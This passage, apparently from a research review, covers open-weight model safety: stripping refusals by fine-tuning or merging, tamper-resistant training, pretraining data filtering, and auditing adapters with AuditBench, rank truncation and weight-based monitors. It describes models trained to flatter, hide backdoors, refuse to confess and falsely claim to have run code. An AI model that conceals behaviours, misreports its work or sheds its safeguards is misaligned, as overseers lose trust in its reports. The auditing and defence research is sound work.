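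When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost knowledge, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18 per cent on the knowledge test, down from 59. Such a model may agree to everything but be too impaired to help with much. Removing a disposition carelessly can therefore ruin a model, but the main results show that this damage is avoidable.

In the same tests, harmless fine-tuning raised the harm scores too, with little loss of ability.

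### Defaults still protect most users

Most people who use an open model will probably never change its weights, so its default behaviour still matters. How much a good default protects people depends on who would cause the harm. It helps almost everyone when the danger is a chatbot encouraging distressed users to self-harm, because those users have no reason to remove it. But if the danger is one person using the model to hurt thousands of others, the default stops only people who aren't determined enough to remove it.

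If one download in 10,000 ended up with its refusals removed, 99.99 per cent of copies would still refuse by default. But at 3 million downloads a month, there would be 300 new copies without refusals every month. The real share is unknown because, as Casper and colleagues point out, it is difficult to track how people use open models.

The person who is "willing" is not always the user, because a company that builds a chatbot on an open model makes the choice for its customers. Those customers cannot see whether the company's fine-tuning removed the model's refusals. Many public adapters were made for a different model from the expected one, which suggests that even people who choose their own downloads can be mistaken about what they have.

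A default disposition also has to work before anyone tampers with it. When government agencies tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

So the argument shows that safety tuning is not an effective barrier to deliberate misuse by people who have some skill or a ready-made modified model, but it doesn't show that safety tuning of open weights is useless.

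### Blending an aligned model back towards its pre-trained version

Some people weaken a model's safety training without wanting a dangerous model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, for example, were trying to fix overconfidence. On a difficult knowledge test, the gap between Gemma-3-12B's confidence and its accuracy averaged 2 percentage points before alignment and 53 points after it. They merged the aligned model with its pre-trained version in various proportions. An equal blend reduced the gap to 27 points and answered 44.1 per cent of the questions correctly, more than either the pre-trained model (42.4) or the aligned one (39.8).

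They then tested how the blending affected safety, using WMDP and the toxicity test ToxiGen. A higher ToxiGen score means a safer model, while a higher WMDP score means more hazardous knowledge. The table also includes Gemma's instruction-following scores from SLERP, the study's main merging method.

| Share of the aligned model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Gemma: instructions followed | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
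|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4% | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 30% | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5% | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5% | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5% | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2% | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1% | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing one-tenth of the pre-trained model into the aligned one lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two-thirds of what alignment had added. The blended model still followed instructions almost as well as before. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain at the same proportion. A merge can therefore keep nearly all of an aligned model's usefulness but lose much of its safety, and a developer who tested only usefulness would not notice.

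Neither test in the sweep measures refusals, which is a large gap. ToxiGen measures toxicity and WMDP measures knowledge, so the results don't show how readily the blended models would help with a crime. Gemma's ToxiGen score also stays at 43.2 or 43.3 for the pre-trained model and the five blends closest to it, which suggests the test cannot detect differences at that level.

### The safety-floor argument

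Hu, Minixhofer and Collier defend the blending with what they call a "Safety Floor". Anyone who wants a model without safety training can already download the pre-trained model. They argue that a blend is always at least as safe as that model, and so adds no new risk.

The reported results do not quite support the claim that a blend is always at least as safe. All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, 15 of the 18 blends scored higher than both of the models they came from, by up to 2.4 points. These differences are small and may be partly noise, especially since neighbouring blends are nearly the same model and don't count as independent evidence. Still, averaging weights does not guarantee that a blend will be no more dangerous than the more dangerous of the two models it came from.

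Added capability is a more serious problem. A person planning harm needs a capable model that will comply with harmful requests. The pre-trained Gemma followed 19 per cent of instructions and solved 16 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. The blend with one-tenth of its weight followed 76 per cent and solved 55 per cent. If that blend had also lost its refusals, it would be more useful to a criminal than either the pre-trained model, which performs poorly, or the other parent, which refuses harmful requests.

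A defender of the argument can reply that a blend should be compared with the most dangerous model someone could already make easily from public weights, rather than with the pre-trained model. Such models include the aligned model with its safety tuning removed. By that comparison, a blend probably adds little danger. But the argument then depends on how easy it is to remove safety tuning, rather than on the pre-trained model being public.

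A model that is ready to download also differs from one that someone could make, because it saves users the skill, hardware and time needed to produce it. The first modified version of a new model with trillions of weights could matter a great deal, while one more version of a small model that already has many hardly matters. The floor argument also doesn't account for people with no bad intentions, who might download a blend for its better-calibrated confidence and get the toxicity as well. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier urge thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a model.

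Above all, the argument takes the public model as given, so it can't justify publishing that model. Each stronger release changes the baseline for the next, and if every developer measures its model against the last one released, each step can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. On ExploitBench, which tracks progress through the stages of developing an exploit, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in an evaluation published by the US standards agency NIST. TechInformed reports that GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, scored 24 per cent. Open models had still not caught up with the best closed ones. On 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

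### Training refusals to resist tampering

Some methods simulate later tampering during safety training, so that the model learns weights from which its refusals are harder to remove.

So far these methods have achieved little. One of them, TAR, reduced the worst harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. But even before any tampering, the protected model scored only about 18 per cent on general knowledge, compared with 45 per cent for the unprotected version. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

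The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used short training with only 2 per cent harmful examples. After some tuning, a method called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Such a defence might help a well-meaning developer whose data contain a few bad examples, even if it could not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues argue that no safeguard can survive unlimited fine-tuning, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough.

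### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter the pre-training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the target was biological knowledge related to weapons. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A keyword search passes any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist. This clears more than 90 per cent of documents.
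2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the target subject.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they applied both filtering stages to part of the data. For a stricter version, they removed every pre-training document the keyword search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. Compared with an unfiltered model, the filtered models showed much less knowledge of the target subject and did as well on unrelated tests.

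The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards compared, uses LoRA adapters to disrupt the model's processing of harmful material. It quickly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but such training did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

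O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good data, since the harmless stand-in data they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering also does not prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers used such prompts together with fine-tuning.

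Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and it withstood adversarial fine-tuning about ten times as well as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did, so a model can recognise a subject it knows little about.

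### Why filtering works less well for dispositions

The successes in filtering training data all concern knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not against simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

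O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering training data works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never saw those documents cannot easily work it out. But a model can learn to flatter without any precise facts, from any text in which people please one another, and no filter could remove all such text and leave a useful language model.

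Filtering therefore offers the least protection for the kind of trait that persona and safety adapters add, but it can reduce how much depends on those traits. If a model knows nothing about making a pathogen more dangerous, its refusal to discuss the subject is still easy to remove, but whoever removes it gains much less.

### What Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem, and Moonshot tried to address it in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not add to the hacking abilities of freely available models. Moonshot evaluated the model with its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

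| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. They achieved Moonshot's stated aim, since the full version would have been about five points ahead of DeepSeek's model and the released one is about five points behind. Moonshot's approach applies the safety-floor argument to a new release, with DeepSeek's model as the floor.

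These scores do not measure how quickly further training would restore the missing skill. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the model probably began with whatever K3 already knew about hacking. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch on filtered data, so an attacker might need far less data to recover the skill in K3.1 Pro than that paper's results suggest.

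## Checking what an adapter changed and whether it was removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or an adapter for one, must either trust the publisher's description or check the weights. An auditor who wants to know what an adapter installed has to discover a behaviour without knowing what to look for. Checking a claim that a trait was removed requires different evidence, because the auditor knows the trait but has to show that it is absent, including on prompts nobody has tried.

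### AuditBench, a set of models with known secrets

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of them from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is flattering every user. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour, as follows:

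1. Train a rank-64 adapter to install the behaviour. Half of these adapters learned from transcripts, with 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing how a fictional model, PRISM-4, had behaved in evaluations.
2. Freeze that adapter and train another on top of it, so that the model does not confess, meaning that it does not reveal the behaviour when someone asks. Half of these adapters learned only from replies that gave nothing away. The other half used a method called KTO, which also penalises replies that confess.
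3. Add the two weight changes together.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before the concealment training, models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts and models trained on documents on about 51 per cent. KTO cut these rates to about 1 and 2 per cent, but all the models still showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama. An auditor therefore learns little by asking a model whether it flatters people.

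Sheshadri and colleagues then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary conversation alone, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write varied raw text for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Because flattery appears in ordinary replies, the investigator reliably found it through conversation, but behaviours confined to particular users or topics were much harder to find.

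### Keeping only the strongest part of a weight change

None of the AuditBench tools examined the weight change itself, which is just a large table of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this table as a sum of simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, and adds to one direction in its output, u. The singular value, σ, is the piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. An adapter of rank r has at most r pieces. SVD works on the product BA, so the result does not depend on how the adapter splits that product into B and A.

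*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a method called rank truncation:

1. Obtain the weight change, by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones if necessary.
2. In each matrix, keep only the strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Add these rank-1 changes to the base model.
4. Ask the resulting model 15 general questions that invite it to admit to unusual habits.
5. Give the answers to an investigator model, which makes ten guesses.

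On AuditBench, the success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on synthetic documents. For models trained on transcripts it was 18 to 38 per cent, about the same as with ordinary questioning. One success was a model that praised Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, the only fault it reported was hedging too much. With the truncated adapter, it reported that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

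The high figure is less unusual than it looks, because Sheshadri and colleagues' text-continuation tool succeeded in 83 to 87 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, also without access to the base model. The two experiments used different investigator models, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### Whether a trait and its concealment are separable

The researchers who developed rank truncation suggest that the strongest piece of the adapter produces the trait and the weaker pieces keep the model from admitting it. If so, discarding the weaker pieces would leave a model that has the trait and admits it.

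A single rank-one piece dominated most of the matrices, as measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For example, singular values of 10 and 3 give (100 + 9)/100 = 1.09. Most matrices in the models trained on documents had a stable rank between 1 and 2. If the piece with strength 10 carries the trait and the piece with strength 3 carries the concealment, truncation separates them perfectly. But if the trait and the concealment respond to the same input direction, they form a single piece, (10u₁ + 3u₂)vᵀ, and truncation removes nothing.

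The researchers call their explanation unverified. They know of no strong theoretical reason why training should put different behaviours into different pieces, and their experiment measured what the truncated model revealed, not what each piece did. The results also have a simpler explanation. Before concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed 59 per cent of the time in these tests, compared with 10.5 per cent for those trained on transcripts. Disrupting the concealment in any way would therefore increase confessions mainly in the models trained on documents, wherever in the weights the concealment was.

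The way Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench also limits what the result shows about a single adapter. They trained one adapter for the trait and another for concealing it, then added the two together. The concealment data included more examples of the trait, so the trait may dominate the sum because both adapters contain it. Comparing the strongest piece of the sum with the strongest pieces of the two original adapters would test this directly. A single adapter trained on both the trait and its concealment might mix them more thoroughly. Even if the two are separable, truncation exposes the trait without removing it. Removing it would require deleting the strongest piece and checking what else was lost, which was not part of the experiment.

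Truncation to rank 1 failed on an adapter with many quirks. This adapter, from an earlier auditing experiment, had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score answers during training, for example by adding a decimal point to whole numbers. The investigator identified none of these biases with one piece per matrix and three with two pieces. With three pieces it again identified three, and it also worked out that they were related to reward models. The weight changes in this adapter were less concentrated than those in AuditBench. An auditor rarely knows how many traits an adapter contains, so finding none at rank 1 does not show that the adapter has none.

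### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, take a different approach, which they call diff interpretation tuning:

1. Train thousands of small adapters on the same base model, each with a known behaviour.
2. Pair each adapter with a question, such as what topic the model was trained on, and the correct answer.
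3. Attach the adapters one at a time, always together with the same additional adapter, the interpreter. Train only the interpreter, so that the combined model gives the correct answers.
4. To audit a new fine-tuned model, attach the interpreter and ask the question.

In the main test, each adapter made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the interpreter on 4,660 adapters and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3-4B, the interpreter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. It still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training. It also worked on higher-rank adapters and, less reliably, on full fine-tuning.

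The method did not transfer to other kinds of behaviour. An interpreter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on adapters trained on news stories, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to report the secret codes instead, but these interpreters got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. To detect dispositions such as flattery, an auditor would probably need an interpreter trained on many adapters that add dispositions, and even then might not learn when the trait appears.

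*LoRAcles* reduces the need for hand-labelled behaviours. It trains many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains a language model to answer questions about those documents using only the adapters' weights. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench, and performance improved with up to 100,000 training adapters. The trained models can also describe some changes made by full fine-tuning, but their answers sometimes include behaviours that don't exist and cover only the most prominent changes.

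*Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, a model card by ceselder, describes a development version in which software computes the adapter's singular directions and feeds them into a language model as if they were words. The language model then writes a sentence about what the adapter does. Nobody has to run the adapted model, which is useful if it might be dangerous. For 48.2 per cent of the AuditBench models, this version gave a right answer in at least one of six attempts, but only 13.1 per cent of its individual answers were right. An auditor should therefore treat each answer as a hypothesis to test in conversation.

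Reading the directions by eye is even riskier. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) matched the strongest directions of several adapters to the words they promoted most. Some of the adapters had learned to play a text-based game of household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one direction in some layer, so finding one did not show what that adapter had learned.

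### Monitoring a model along its strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular directions to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in two matrices of each layer.
2. Take the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
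4. Flag any later prompt that falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

If n − 1 ordinary prompts set the range for a direction, the next one has a 1/n chance of exceeding the maximum and the same chance of falling below the minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1 per cent would take about 256,000 prompts. In tests on backdoored models, the measured rates were below 1 per cent.

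These models stopped refusing when a trigger appeared. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the replies to triggered prompts. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary prompts.

The weaker result suggests that the monitor can miss dispositions. A flattery adapter is active on almost every prompt, so its activity becomes part of the normal range and isn't flagged. For such traits, an auditor can instead read the conversations that produced the lowest and highest values in each range. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three public chat models, using a million conversations. After finding that several of the directions in Qwen2.5 seemed to concern emoji, they gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its replies, compared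 with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

Failing to find a direction is weaker evidence about what training changed than finding one. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the labels for OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

### Spectral signs of harmful compliance

Identifying a harmful adapter from a few statistics about its weights would be quicker still. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some on good answers and others on pairs of answers with the preferences swapped, so that the model came to prefer the harmful or unhelpful answer. Paul then trained a classifier on the size, concentration and direction of each adapter's singular components.

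The classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones without error. Across 24 adapters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful answers. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2 per cent for the healthy ones.

The classifier could have separated the healthy adapters from the altered ones by training method alone, so the experiment does not show that it detects harm. All the healthy adapters were trained on examples in the ordinary way, while all the altered ones in that correlation were trained on preferences. Paul notes that the correlation mostly reflects the boundary between the two groups. Better evidence comes from adapters that shared a training method and differed only in which preferences Paul had swapped. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but there were only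 five of them.

Paul also built adapters without training, by inserting chosen directions into the weights. The classifier rated all of them healthier than any adapter trained on swapped preferences. The untrained adapters made the model produce gibberish, so the result may not apply to working adapters made in other ways. Still, a clean score from such a classifier is weak evidence about an adapter whose history is unknown. Paul did not test adapters that combine several objectives, as merged adapters would.

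### What each method needs, and what merging destroys

| Method | Base model | Separate adapter | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank truncation | Needed | Not needed | None |
| Diff interpretation tuning | Needed to train the interpreter | Not needed | Thousands of adapters with known behaviours |
| LoRAcles | Needed to make the training adapters | Normally the input | Tens of thousands of adapters trained on known documents |
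| Singular-direction monitoring | Needed for reliable results | Not needed | Many ordinary prompts |
| Spectral classifier | Needed to make the training adapters | The input in Paul's tests | Labelled adapters for each training method |

These methods still work after a single adapter has been folded into the base weights, because an auditor can subtract the original base weights to recover the change. Rounding may have altered the change, as it did in the Nemotron model, but the rounded version is the right one to audit because it is what the released model contains.

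Merging several adapters loses more information. If one adapter adds 3 to a weight and another adds 2, the merged model shows a change of 5, as it would if they had added 4 and 1. The auditor can study the total but generally cannot work out what each adapter contributed. Developers often also compress the merged change into a single small adapter. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that compression by SVD keeps the strongest directions, so adapters with small weight changes tend to lose the most. Auditing methods that look only at the strongest directions have the same bias, so they might describe a large persona adapter correctly but miss a small one that weakens refusals.

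The options are worse without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* instead compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. If the base model is unavailable, a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference. This method matched rank truncation on AuditBench. *Diff Mining* also compares output probabilities, but uses the base model as the reference. It found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in one set of tests.

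### A checklist for a claimed removal

When someone claims to have removed a trait, the auditor already knows what to look for. The four tests of a clean removal then become a checklist, with one step before them:

1. **Name the reference model.** Record exactly which weights the result should match, and what the developer did to remove the trait.
2. **Test for the trait.** Use new phrasings and many subjects, and compare the rate with the reference model's, not with zero. Do not rely on asking the model about itself.
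3. **Test everything else.** Measure skills, refusals and answers to harmless requests, then compare the two models' free-form replies for differences nobody predicted.
4. **Compare output probabilities.** Compute the KL divergence for each prompt, and read the replies to the prompts with the largest values.
5. **Try to bring the trait back.** Train both models on the same examples of the trait and compare how fast they learn it.

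Testing with random prompts can only set an upper limit on how often a trait appears. If none of 300 replies shows it, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. The open-ended comparison in step 3 matters because a fixed evaluation can detect only what its designers chose to measure, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to make step 5 more sensitive. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their replies. One of them endorsed users' faulty reasoning. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt could not distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues then trained all the models on 450 open examples of the behaviour,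 updating only 5 per cent of the weights. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than the control.

To compare different behaviours, Kane and colleagues divide the score after limited training by the score after full training. A public Qwen model known to claim falsely that it had run code scored 0.64 for that behaviour with 5 per cent of its adapter's weights trained, and 0 for two behaviours it was not known to have. The percentage matters because training too many weights lets every model learn the behaviour, while training too few teaches nothing. They have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. It is reasonable to guess that the method could help check removals, but they tested it on hidden behaviours, not removed ones.

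### The checklist applied to a flattery adapter

Suppose a company adds a flattery adapter to a writing assistant. The base model praises weak work in 10 per cent of test replies, and the adapter raises this to 70 per cent. After complaints, the company says it has removed the flattery.

If the company **detached the adapter**, the auditor compares the weights now in use with the original base weights. If the files are identical, steps 2 to 5 need no experiments. The auditor should still confirm that the software has no other adapter loaded and that the company has cleared any cache from the flattering model.

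If the company had folded the adapter in and then subtracted it, the files may or may not be identical. If they differ and the assistant now praises weak work in 3 per cent of replies, the company has probably subtracted too much, because the target is the base model's rate of 10 per cent, not zero. The assistant would then be harsher than it was originally, and step 3 might show that it now finds faults in good work too. The auditor can also apply SVD to the remaining weight change. If this points along the flattery adapter's strongest directions with the sign reversed, that would also suggest that the company subtracted too much. If the company had lost the original adapter and subtracted a substitute, much of the original change may remain, and step 5 becomes essential.

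If the company **trained the flattery away**, the weights will differ, and a flattery rate of exactly 10 per cent would not prove that the flattery was gone. The assistant may have learned to be candid about poems and business plans but still flatter people who mention their children. It may also have learned to deny flattering anyone, as the AuditBench models learned not to confess. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that backdoors have survived several kinds of further training, and that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better.

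Step 5 is especially important here because of rehearsal priming. It requires the fairer comparison described earlier, against a copy of the base model trained on the same corrective examples. If the assistant relearns flattery faster than this copy learns it, some of the original trait probably remains.

Signs of flattery in the weight change would not prove that the flattery remains, because training a model to avoid something can itself create a direction for it. In three models trained to forget certain subjects, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flagged 36 to 95 per cent of replies about those subjects, but this alone doesn't show that the knowledge had survived. Changing the activations along the monitored directions gave stronger evidence, restoring 77 per cent of one model's original performance on a test of hazardous biology. An auditor could similarly check whether moving the writing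 assistant's activations along a suspicious direction brings the flattery back.

### Why separate approvals do not add up

An audit of one adapter covers that adapter on a particular base model at a particular strength. It doesn't cover the adapter in combination with others, because adapters that each look harmless can jointly weaken refusals. In AuditBench, an auditor could have found many of the document-trained behaviours by asking the model about them, until Sheshadri and colleagues added another adapter that stopped the model from disclosing them. A pure concealment adapter might seem to do nothing when tested alone on the base model, since there would be nothing to conceal.

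Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. A library of 20 approved adapters contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If developers can use each adapter at five strengths, the pairs alone have 4,750 possible settings. It is more practical to audit the combination a developer intends to release, at the intended strengths and after any folding, rounding or compression. The developer should keep the base model and the separate adapters so that the auditor can remove one adapter at a time and find out which ones a problem depends on.
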